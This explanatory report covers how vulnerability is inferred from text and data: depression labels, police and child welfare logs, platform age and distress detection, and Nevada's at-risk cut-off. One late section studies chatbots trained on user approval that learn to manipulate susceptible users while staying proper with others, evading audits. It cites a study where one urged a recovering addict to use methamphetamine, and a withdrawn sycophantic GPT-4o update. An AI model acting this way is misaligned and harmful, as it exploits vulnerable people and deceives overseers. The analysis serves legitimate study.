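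Questionnaires avoid the circularity because people answer them separately from posting. The most common is the PHQ-9, which asks about nine symptoms of depression. Results are much weaker with this label. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.39 between people's scores and their Facebook posts or text messages, and an AUC of 0.63 for Instagram. A correlation of 0.39 means the text accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores.

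The questionnaire can be wrong too. *DepressLLM* (2025) describes two participants whose PHQ-9 scores of 5 and 6 put them in the depressed class, while a model given their own accounts predicted 0. Two psychiatrists agreed with the model and suspected that symptoms unrelated to mood had raised one of the scores. Many other studies set the cut-off at 10, which would have put both people in the non-depressed class.

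Text carries some information about depression. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that measured depression independently, through a questionnaire or a diagnosis. It excluded studies that relied only on social media, partly because of the circularity. Pooled accuracy was 0.80. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of depressed people and the share of other people classified correctly, was 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the reviewers took the best model from each study. Most of the text came from interviews or answers to set questions, and accuracy was highest for structured clinical interviews, which ask everyone for the information a model needs. *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* pooled 36 studies of social media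 and also found a large effect, but pooling can't correct labels that select the wrong people.

### Models trained on stand-ins, tested on patients

In the clearest test of these labels, *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained three models to detect schizophrenia in Twitter users, each with a different stand-in for a diagnosis. The first model learned from followers of a support organisation's account, and the second from people who had announced that they had schizophrenia. For the third, psychiatrists read 635 such announcements, with the posts around them, and kept the 153 they judged genuine. Each model compared its group with similar Twitter users who had not mentioned schizophrenia, using common words and phrases and measures of emotion and style.

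The researchers also recruited 88 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed and 55 people whom clinicians had screened and found healthy. All of them shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers trained a fourth model on 80% of this group, then tested how well all four models identified the patients among the remaining 29 people.

| Training label | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
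|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Announced a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Announced a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that performed best on its own data performed worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 is well below chance and means that it scored the healthy person higher than the patient in four out of five pairs. The model built from announcements that psychiatrists had checked did much better, but it flagged nearly everyone.

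Followers of the support account often wrote "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", so these words raised a person's score, while swearing lowered it. Models flagged a healthy participant who joked about being mentally ill, and missed one patient who swore a lot and another who mostly posted about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the stand-ins identify people who talk openly about schizophrenia and look for support online, which the patients in their study seldom did.

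The test included only nine healthy people, so one different answer moves a rate by eleven percentage points. Also, 99% of the posts from patients and healthy participants came from Facebook, while all the training data for the stand-ins came from Twitter. The patient model therefore had the advantage of learning from the same mix of sites it faced in the test. The researchers argued that language on the two sites was equivalent because a measure of word similarity gave 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy participants. But a similar measure gave 0.91 between the patients and the support account's followers, two groups the researchers treated as far apart, so the scores are weak evidence of equivalence.

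So the study can't show how much of the collapse came from bad labels and how much from the change of site. The ranking of the three stand-ins is more informative, because all three models went through the same change from Twitter. Having psychiatrists check the announcements helped, and following an account was the weakest evidence of illness. Even the clinical label covers only people aged 15 to 35 who had reached psychiatric care, and people who are ill but have never seen a doctor may write differently.

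### New platforms, languages and groups

Later work has mostly tested models on other collections of posts without going back to patients. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained models to sort 35,556 posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. On further posts from the same collection, the AUC was about 0.98. For three of the four models, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments and to about 0.60 on tweets. The fourth had already been trained on the full Reddit collection used in the test. One of the other three had been trained on a mixture that included that collection, so its Reddit score may be too high.

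That drop probably overstates the effect of changing platforms. The Reddit and Twitter posts were labelled for emotions, not mental health, so Pall and Yadav counted sadness as depression and anger as stress. A model was therefore marked wrong when it correctly did not classify a sad tweet as depression. The training posts were also much longer, averaging 118 words against about 14 for the Reddit comments. Further training on a few hundred labelled examples from the new platform raised the AUC by 0.216 on average, but the models learned the new labels from those examples as well as the new style.

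*The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026) cites several earlier studies that also support this general worry. In those studies, models trained on announced diagnoses or forum membership relied on surface words and performed worse on new data. Many "external" tests also use data similar to the training data. For example, *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* tested its model on other Reddit communities, in English, with the same kind of label. It lists what remains untested, including other platforms, other populations, later years and patients with a clinician's diagnosis.

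Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can classify a post from written instructions without any special training. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on eight collections of posts about depression or suicide, in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the positive posts and raises few false alarms. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed, scored between 0.84 and 0.95 when instructed to reason step by step. These scores show good agreement with the labels, but experts had labelled only four of the eight collections.

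Raihan and colleagues then had software translate the posts into English and back, and the scores fell. They conclude that the size of the loss depends on the language. With the step-by-step instructions, however, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight collections. Real losses are rarely identical, so the figures are poor evidence about which languages have the largest losses.

Without special training, language models can miss most at-risk people, including those at highest risk. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested a large Arabic-centred model on call transcripts. Before further training, the model found 12.8% of the at-risk calls and none of the high-risk ones. After training on labelled calls, it found 74.4% of the at-risk calls. A general-purpose model reading English translations improved from 38.5% to 76.9%.

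Differences between groups of people look smaller. In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024), the AUC was 0.83 for both women and men in a general sample, 0.78 for older women and 0.75 for older men. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language models as psychiatric screeners ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 across racial groups, but that range also covers several models and disorders, so it doesn't measure a racial gap. When one model screened for depression, its accuracy was 0.86 in the youngest of three age groups, 0.87 in the middle group and 0.93 in the oldest.

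### Reading police logs

Text that officials write about people raises other problems, because those people did not choose the words and may never see them. Police logs in particular contain a lot of information about mental illness, drink, drugs and homelessness that never reaches a database field. Police officers in Britain report that 40% to 75% of their work involves vulnerable people, according to the Vulnerability & Policing Futures Research Centre's *Using AI to estimate how often UK police encounter vulnerable people* (2026). Analyses of database fields give lower figures.

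Researchers at the centre first tried language models on public reports by the Boston police. For *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2024), two non-experts labelled 500 reports for mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They disagreed on 24% of the reports for substance misuse and about 10% for each of the other categories, and the research team settled these cases. The models were very good at recognising reports with no sign of these vulnerabilities. When GPT-4o answered "negative" ten times out of ten, it matched the human label in 99% to 100% of cases. Its positive and inconclusive answers were less reliable.

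The team also changed the race and sex of the person in 100 reports, and the chance of a flag moved by at most 5.4 percentage points. This is reassuring about how the models process reports, but the test can't show whether officers describe similar behaviour differently depending on who the person is.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) then applied the method to 2,977 logs from a British force, covering three months in one area. The logs could not leave a secure computer, so the researchers used a small model that ran on it. They trained this model on 10,000 Boston examples that a larger model had labelled. It often gave different answers for the same log, so they ran it five times on each passage and combined the results into "no evidence", "uncertain" or "strong evidence".

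A human reviewer then checked the model's labels on 250 passages. "No evidence" was right at least 96% of the time in every category. "Strong evidence" was right in 57 of 57 passages for mental ill health and 29 of 29 for homelessness, but in only 16 of 34 for substance misuse, where the model mistook a single use of drugs for a long-term problem or confused alcohol with drugs. The "uncertain" labels were mostly poor; for example, the model counted hotel stays as homelessness and hospital visits as mental illness.

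Relins and Birks used these error rates to correct the totals:

| | Incidents the model flagged | Corrected estimate | 95% interval for the estimate | Flags that were right (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 876 (29.4%) | 682 (22.9%) | 19.4–26.7% | 65% |
| Alcohol dependence | 353 (11.9%) | 244 (8.2%) | 6.3–10.3% | 62% |
| Substance misuse | 380 (12.8%) | 150 (5.0%) | 3.7–6.5% | 38% |
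| Homelessness | 290 (9.7%) | 87 (2.9%) | 2.1–4.0% | 29% |

A flag here means either "uncertain" or "strong evidence". The last column is calculated from the reviewer's findings. For homelessness, all the "strong" labels the reviewer checked were right, and 7 of the 50 "uncertain" ones had some real evidence behind them. Applying these rates to the 49 strong and 241 uncertain incidents gives 49 + 0.14 × 241, or about 83 correct flags out of 290. The researchers' fuller method also accounts for the uncertainty from reviewing only 250 passages, and gives an estimate of 87 incidents.

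The estimates count incidents whose logs contain signs of a problem. They don't show how many people have that problem, because one person may account for many calls and a log may contain no sign that a caller is very unwell. All the corrections depend on a single reviewer, who could see the model's label and may sometimes have agreed with it for that reason. Relins and Birks reply that any competent reviewer would catch errors such as the hotel stays, which seems right for the largest corrections.

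The force's own records were no better as a benchmark. Control room staff can mark an incident as involving mental ill health, and they had marked 358 logs. The model found no evidence of it in 121 of these, and strong evidence in 220 unmarked logs. When the researchers checked some of the 121, they found prank calls, dropped calls and traffic incidents, though staff may have known things that the log left out. A model trained on these marks would learn to predict when staff mark a log, which may differ from whether the incident involved mental ill health.

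### Case notes in child welfare

Results look stronger for similar text in child welfare files. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) took investigation narratives from one Midwestern state that a model had already marked as involving a substance problem. They then used a model small enough to run on an agency's own computers to identify the substances. A human reviewer checked 100 flagged narratives for each of seven substance types. The flags were correct every time for alcohol and opioids, 99% of the time for cannabis and stimulants, and 92% of the time for sedatives.

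However, only 56% of the flags for hallucinogens and 35% of those for inhalants were right. Drug names such as "heroin" seldom mean anything else, but child welfare workers often mention paint, gas and cleaning products when they describe a home. In one narrative, someone had used acid to dissolve crack cocaine, and the model mistook the acid for LSD. Hallucinogen and inhalant use is also rare, so a few misreadings among many families can outnumber the true cases.

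This is good evidence that the model correctly identifies what caseworkers wrote. It is weaker evidence about missed cases, because the reviewers searched for those with keywords in only 100 narratives. It also doesn't establish that the parent used the drug. Some narratives repeat a neighbour's suspicion, and if the software records that in a field marked "opioids", a risk model later trained on the field can't distinguish a rumour from a positive drug test.

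### Counting a problem and flagging a person

Perron and colleagues propose using their labels to follow trends, such as whether opioids are giving way to stimulants across a state. Relins and Birks want to estimate demand on the police. For these purposes, individual mistakes matter much less than the size and direction of the average mistake. If reviewers know that about 71% of homelessness flags are wrong, analysts can reduce the total by 71% and report a range around the result.

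A 71% reduction can be applied to a total, but not to one person's flag. Based on the reviewer's findings, an incident labelled "uncertain" for homelessness has a 14% chance of containing real evidence of it, but the findings don't identify which incidents do. A person who stayed in a hotel can have the same label as a person who slept in a doorway. Relins and Birks therefore argue strongly against using their labels to pick out or prioritise cases, even though they defend the totals.

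Random errors can cancel out in a statewide count but still affect individual parents. Perron and colleagues ran their model twice on about 15,000 records, and the stimulant label matched 92.1% of the time. About 1,200 records therefore got a different label in the second run, although their text had not changed. If as many records gained the label as lost it, the statewide count would be the same in both runs. But whether a parent among the 1,200 had a record of stimulant use would depend on which run the agency kept.

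Corrected totals can still be wrong, because the corrections hold only for text like the text the reviewer checked. If officers change how they write, or another force uses different shorthand, the old error rates may no longer apply, and the software would give no warning. An error that is more common for one group would also distort comparisons between groups, even if the overall total were right.

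A model's flag is often better than the alternative. Control room staff mark incidents inconsistently, and the Boston coders disagreed with each other on up to a quarter of the reports. Newer and larger models would probably stop mistaking hotels for homelessness, but GPT-4o was over-cautious in the Boston test too, and often called reports inconclusive where people saw no sign of vulnerability. Even a better model can't recover information that an officer left out of the report.

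For individual cases, the most defensible use of the model is probably to set aside the logs it classifies as having no evidence and have a person read the rest. For mental ill health in the British data, that would mean reading 876 logs instead of 2,977. The reviewer found evidence in 5 of the 131 passages that the model had classified as having none, which suggests that about 80 of the 2,101 logs set aside would also contain some. An analyst estimating demand can add those 80 to the total, but nobody would read the logs of the people concerned.

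## How do platforms infer that a user is a child, distressed or easily influenced?

Platforms have much more data about a user than the text of a post or a police log provides, including when the user logs in, what they watch, whom they follow and how long they stay. Platforms can also change what the user sees within seconds, without involving a caseworker or officer.

To estimate something a user never stated, such as being under 18, a company trains a model on accounts for which it thinks it knows the answer, much as Allegheny County trained its model on past cases. Age is the easiest trait to check because a passport can confirm it. A company has much less evidence for checking whether someone is distressed or easily influenced, since no document can confirm either.

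### Estimating age

Platforms used to ask for a date of birth and mostly accept the answer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now also uses software to analyze whole profiles. According to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), the software looks for birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades in posts, comments, bios and captions. In some countries it also scans photos and videos for visual signs of age. Meta said in a July correction that this involves no biometric data because the software does not identify the people shown.

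A mother who posts about her son's birthday party and exam results produces some of the same signals as a child, and she could lose her account if a platform mistakes her for one. If Meta judges that a user is under 13, it deactivates the account, then deletes it unless the user proves their age. If it judges that a user is a teenager, even one who gave an adult birthday, it moves them to a Teen Account, which limits who can contact them and what they see.

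To predict a ChatGPT user's age, OpenAI relies more on how they use the chatbot. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the age of the account, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. Users predicted to be teenagers keep their accounts, but ChatGPT restricts some content, such as violent or romantic roleplay, and OpenAI shows them no ads. The prediction can change, so an adult may be moved from the ordinary version to the teenage one. Android Authority reports that OpenAI treats users as under 18 when the software can't tell their age.

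An adult who objects to having their age inferred can verify it through another company, Persona, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once the user has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Avoiding the prediction therefore requires giving more sensitive evidence to a third party, and the option isn't available on every account.

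Appeals also produce selective labels. When an adult misclassified as a teenager verifies their age, the company gets a confirmed mistake to learn from. It gets no such confirmation from adults who put up with the teenage version or leave, or from teenagers whom the software took for adults. A small number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are accurate.

OpenAI gives no error rates on its help page, and eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) reports that Meta published none with its May announcement. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly all US states up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims that it designed its platforms to hook children. The settlement also sets some limits for Meta, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation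 (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, has published and criticised many of the terms.

Within a year, Meta must use some method to check the age of every user in those states. After two years, its own methods may misclassify as adults no more than 5% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Commercial methods must meet limits of 3% and 10% within one year. These limits don't count children who trick the check. The settlement sets no limit on adults misclassified as teenagers, though Meta must let them appeal.

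That omission matters because most users are adults. Suppose 10,000 people say they are adults and 500 of them are really 13 to 17. One of Meta's own methods catches 95% of the 500, which complies with the settlement. The outcome for adults could still be any of these:

| Adults wrongly flagged | Teenagers caught | Adults treated as teenagers | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 475 | 190 | 29% |
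| 10% | 475 | 950 | 67% |
| 30% | 475 | 2,850 | 86% |

Meta has its own reason to avoid misclassifying adults as teenagers. The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, not counting long videos, and an adult under that limit would see fewer ads. Meta has less reason to avoid this error for adults who rarely log in.

### Results from Australia

Australia has tested age checks nationally since 10 December 2025, when its law began requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by eSafety, the national online safety regulator.

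Meta (2026) reported that by the end of June it had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s. In November it added the age range that parents can set on an Apple device to its list of age signals. The total had reached 1,536,000 by 6 December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), so Meta removed more accounts in the last five months than in the seven before. One child may have several accounts, and the totals don't show how many of Meta's judgements were wrong.

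eSafety's *Early days, early insights* gives a better measure, from a study that follows more than 4,000 children and their parents. It reports that about 52% of children aged 10 to 15 had an account on a restricted platform before the law took effect and 42% had one three months later. The share who used such a platform at all fell only from 86% to 81%, since a child can watch videos without an account or use someone else's. About half of the children who kept their accounts said that no platform had checked their age. For others, the account listed them as 16 or older or a check had overestimated their age. Few had relied on a parent's help, another person's ID or software that hides their location.

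Most of these children kept their accounts because nobody had checked their age, and few had got around a check. This supports inferring age, or at least verifying it, since asking for a birthday stopped few of them. The survey was done in March and April, before most of Meta's removals, so the share with accounts may have fallen further.

Platforms that did check ages made the most mistakes near the age limit. Software that estimates age from a face can usually tell a ten-year-old from a thirty-year-old, but it is much less reliable at 15. eSafety criticised platforms for inviting users who had already said they were 14 or 15 to take such a test. Some allowed ten or more attempts, when the usual recommendation is no more than five. If a 15-year-old had a 20% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give a 67% chance of passing at least once and ten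 would give 89%. Attempts with the same face aren't independent, so the real increase is smaller, but extra attempts still make a child more likely to pass.

Reports from parents did not reliably correct false ages. In one of eSafety's illustrative cases, a girl joins at 12 and claims to be 14, so two years later the platform lists her as 16. Her mother reports her real age, and the platform asks for a lawyer's letter to prove she is the girl's mother.

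eSafety received some complaints from people aged 16 or over who had lost access, but saw no sign of a widespread problem. It was relying largely on people who wrote in, so the number of wrongly blocked adults remains uncertain.

### Detecting distress in a conversation

A chatbot company can look for signs of distress in what a person types, but it has no record that confirms distress the way a birth certificate confirms age. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that the company wrote with advice from clinicians. The guides set out the features of sensitive conversations and the replies the company wants or doesn't want from the model. The guide on emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment to the chatbot that harms a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

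OpenAI then estimated how often its users showed such signs in a given week. It had recently put ChatGPT's audience at about 800 million people a week, which gives the numbers in the last column:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
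| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people are counted in more than one row. Because the signs are rare, the software's mistakes can also change the totals a lot. If no users were planning suicide but the software wrongly flagged 0.15% of them, it would still produce the figure of 1.2 million. OpenAI did not publish the software's error rates with these estimates, though it warned that small differences in measurement could change the estimates significantly.

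The company also accepts false positives to catch more real cases. Because real cases are so rare, most flags may be wrong even if the software is accurate. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a gentler reply and a helpline number, but not if it leads to a call to the police.

OpenAI reported that the updated model fell short of its guides 65% to 80% less often in real use. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other about the replies 71% to 77% of the time, but this doesn't establish that clinicians would agree with the software about which users were in danger. The schizophrenia study showed that models can look accurate on labelled posts and fail on patients, and OpenAI's figures include no test against diagnoses.

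Since May 2026, adults using ChatGPT have been able to name a friend, relative or caregiver whom OpenAI may alert if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern about self-harm (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The alert contains no chat transcript, and OpenAI aims to review each case within an hour, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. The user can remove the contact at any time.

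This design limits the harm a wrong guess can do because the user agreed beforehand, a person checks the flag, and the contact learns little. Meta's settlement gives teenagers less privacy. A teenager who wants looser limits must link their account to a parent's, and the parent is then told about repeated searches about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders and given the names of people who message the teenager. EFF objects that teenagers have to give up so much privacy to control their own settings.

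### What Facebook showed an advertiser

Companies can also use estimates of mood to sell things. In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document that two Australian Facebook executives had prepared for a major bank. The document described how Facebook could tell when people as young as 14 felt "worthless", "insecure", "anxious" or "a failure", and mentioned moments when young people "need a confidence boost". *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) summarises the press coverage.

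Facebook confirmed that one of its researchers had done the analysis and that the company had shared it with an advertiser. It called the article's premise misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

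The analysis and its presentation to an advertiser are documented, but its use in advertising is not. Even if Facebook's denial is true, the analysis could still enable harm. According to *The Australian*, the document described how young people's emotions changed over the week, with confidence-building as the theme from Monday to Thursday. A gym could use that pattern to advertise to all teenagers on a Tuesday, without knowing how any one of them felt.

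In April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this information with advertisers. She said, for example, that a girl who deleted a selfie might be shown an ad for a beauty product. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

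Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook when the 2017 document appeared, so her account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But the company contradicts her on the main point, and neither her testimony nor the document is a record of an ad campaign. Records of what advertisers bought and how Facebook chose who saw the ads would settle the dispute.

The evidence that companies sell lists of people in difficulty is firmer. In 2013, US Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that data brokers, companies that compile and sell information about consumers, were selling groups called "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". Ten years later, The Markup examined a list of about 650,000 advertising segments from Xandr, an advertising company. Some segments covered people the sellers considered prone to depression, and another covered people labelled "easily deflated".

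These lists show what was on sale, but not how many people on a list matched its name or what advertisers sent them. As with the map of diabetes risk in Houston, the effect depends on who uses the list. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, noted in 2014 that a seller of sugar-free food could use a segment called "Diabetes Interest" to offer discounts, while an insurer could use it to class the same people as higher risk.

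Meta announced in late 2021 that it would remove advertising options that referred to sensitive subjects, including health causes. This stops advertisers from choosing such an audience by name, but software that looks for people likely to click can still find many of the same people.

### Learning who is susceptible without a label

Strümke and colleagues call a person vulnerable if a lasting or temporary psychological state makes it particularly hard for them to choose freely with the consequences in mind. This definition is narrower than exposure to harm in general, but it suits their subject, recommender systems, which choose the next video, post or product for each user. Designers usually set these systems to maximise something like clicks or viewing time. If a depressed user lingers on hopeless videos, the system supplies more of them without having or needing a variable for depression,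 just as it would supply more taco recipes to someone who lingers on those.

The paper gives other examples of pairings where this could happen, such as poor impulse control with in-game purchases, and mania or other risk-taking states with online gambling. The researchers did not measure how often real systems do this.

In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* ran automated accounts on TikTok and had one of them linger on sad videos. Soon about 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that automated accounts don't behave like real people, who have varied interests. That is a fair objection to the 93% figure, though a person in a very low mood may have narrower interests than usual.

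The same can happen when a company trains a chatbot on users' approval. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. They rate an honest reply 7 out of 10 and a reply that encourages a bad decision 9. Everyone else rates the same replies 7 and 2.

A chatbot that treats everyone alike does best by being honest, since the harmful reply would earn an average of only 2.1. If it can recognise the 2%, it does better still by being honest with most people and harmful to them:

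0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04

The average rating rises by 0.04, and 98 of every 100 conversations are as good as before, so an auditor who checked the average or read a few transcripts would probably notice nothing.

The harmful reply scores higher on average only if the chatbot can recognise susceptible users fairly reliably. If p is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, the condition is 9p + 2(1 − p) > 7, or p > 71%. Since only 2% of users are susceptible, a cue has to be over 120 times as common among them as among other users to raise p that far. A single word is unlikely to be that strong a cue, but a long conversation about a person's addiction and loneliness might be. A much weaker cue would be enough if other users disliked the harmful reply less.

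In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a chatbot on user feedback leads it to manipulate users. They trained a chatbot to get better ratings from language models that played the users, in settings such as therapy-like chats and help with bookings. Some simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and the chatbot learned to give them. In one conversation, it encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

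When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned, without any label for susceptibility, to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others. Adding safety training and having another model filter out bad conversations each helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot became manipulative in subtler ways.

The researchers designed the susceptible users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would respond like them. It shows that a small share of such users is enough to create an incentive for harmful replies, if their conversations reveal that they are susceptible and they rate those replies highly. Companies also train on many signals besides approval, which could outweigh that incentive.

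In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. This shows that rewarding user approval can make a deployed chatbot more flattering. But OpenAI described a general change in the model and did not report that it had treated susceptible users differently.

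### Does protection require the inference?

Platforms have a stronger reason to infer age than distress or susceptibility to influence. Children who lie about their birthday get an adult's account unless somebody checks, and many in Australia kept their accounts because nobody checked. A chatbot also has to recognise a suicidal message to respond to it carefully.

Some protections require no inference about age or vulnerability because a company could give them to everyone. EFF points out that adults would also benefit from time limits they set themselves, chronological feeds and an easy way to turn off autoplay. But optional tools help only the people who use them, and a compulsory two-hour limit for everyone would be a heavy burden on adults. To enforce a ban on under-16s, a platform has to find out who is under 16.

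A chatbot can offer a helpline in response to what someone has just written without keeping a record of their distress. Storing a flag would allow it to detect a decline over several weeks, which might save a life, but would also create a list of distressed people that someone else could use. The 2017 document shows how easily a company can take an analysis of teenagers' moods to an advertiser.

Critics are right that labelling users as vulnerable creates a new danger, because a company can sell the label, a court can demand it and a thief can steal it. But a system that maximises viewing time or approval may learn to exploit depressed users even if nobody has labelled them. To detect this, an auditor has to compare how the system treats vulnerable people and others, and so needs some way to tell who is vulnerable. Strümke and colleagues propose tests of this kind. An auditor could run them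 on volunteers who have filled in a questionnaire, as studies of depression do, without labelling every user of the platform.

An estimate of who is distressed can be accurate enough to sell to advertisers who want to exploit those people, but too inaccurate to justify restricting anyone's account. Suppose 5% of users are distressed, and a model picks out a group in which 15% are. An advertiser who targets that group is three times as likely to reach a distressed person as one who targets users at random, and loses almost nothing by showing the ad to the other 85%. A company that locked every account in the group would lock 85% of them by mistake.

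Limits on reuse matter as much as accuracy, and the law already imposes some. Meta's settlement bars the company from using data it keeps on users known to be under 13 for advertising or to optimise its algorithms. It also requires Meta to delete most of the data it collects solely to check age. But these terms do not cover the result of the check, so Meta can keep the label "teen" or "adult" after deleting the data behind it.

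## How do cut-offs and default values change who counts as at risk?

The cut-off that turns a score into an at-risk category may depend more on a budget or a convention than on anyone's risk. Moving it can add thousands of people to the category or remove them, even though nothing in their lives has changed.

An *absolute* threshold is a fixed level of risk, such as 20%. A *relative* threshold depends on how a person compares with others. An agency with a *capacity-based* threshold works down the list until it runs out of places. Here are six people under all three:

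| Person | Predicted risk | Absolute: 20% or more | Relative: top third | Capacity: four places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| B | 30% | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| C | 22% | Flagged | – | Flagged |
| D | 18% | – | – | Flagged |
| E | 10% | – | – | – |
| F | 4% | – | – | – |

If everyone's risk halves, the absolute threshold flags only A. The relative threshold still flags A and B, and the agency still fills its four places. If everyone's risk stays the same but the agency's budget shrinks to one place, B, C and D lose their places.

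A relative threshold fixes the number of flags in advance, which makes planning easy but means the number can't be used to tell whether a problem is growing or shrinking. The Allegheny protocols and the ten equal bands of the Danish score are both relative, but they compare people with past cases, so the share they flag can change over time.

### Nevada's lowest fifth

Nevada pays school districts extra for pupils it classifies as at risk. Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 387.1211* (2022) defined an at-risk pupil as one eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches, unless the State Board of Education prescribed another measure. A 2023 law changed the definition to a pupil "within the quintile of pupils determined to be most in need" of help to graduate (Nevada Revised Statutes, *NRS 387.1211*). A quintile is a fifth, so the law sets the size of the category before any pupil is assessed.

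Nevada identifies at-risk pupils using a score from Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company whose software its schools already used for attendance, behaviour and grades. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that the company's model weighs 75 factors, including test scores, household size and how often parents log in to see grades. It gives each pupil a score between 50 and 150, and a lower score means a lower chance of graduating on time. The company regards pupils below the 5th percentile as high risk and those between the 5th and 20th as medium risk. Its founder, Charlie Kratsch, said that states were free to draw the line elsewhere, but Nevada kept the 20th percentile, which in the first year meant a score of 72 or lower.

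State officials gave two reasons for the cut-off. The share of pupils it selected roughly matched the 19% of Nevada pupils who had failed to graduate on time in recent years, and it left enough money per pupil to be useful. The similar percentages don't show that the two groups contain the same children.

The change caused an outcry. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a reprinted New York Times report from 2024, put the fall at more than 270,000 pupils to fewer than 65,000. Official figures from the Nevada Department of Education and, for 2025–26, from Brown and Tonking (2026), in *Updates from Enrollment Trends and Weighted Funding Work Groups*, confirm it:

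| School year | Test | Pupils who met it | Pupils funded as at risk | Money | Per funded pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Lunch eligibility | Not given separately | 271,618 | $66.9m | $246 |
| 2023–24 | Lowest fifth of scores | 97,395 | 63,049 | $197.8m | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | Lowest fifth of scores | 94,673 | 60,727 | $200.1m | $3,294 |
| 2025–26 | Lowest fifth of scores | 95,477 | 50,970 | $168.3m | $3,301 |

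More pupils met the test than were funded as at risk because Nevada pays for each pupil under only one heading. If a pupil in the lowest fifth is also learning English or has a disability, the school gets the larger payment for that instead, and the pupil drops out of the at-risk count. In 2023–24 this removed 34,346 children whom the score had flagged. The like-for-like fall is 77% if the old count also left such pupils out, and 64% if it included them.

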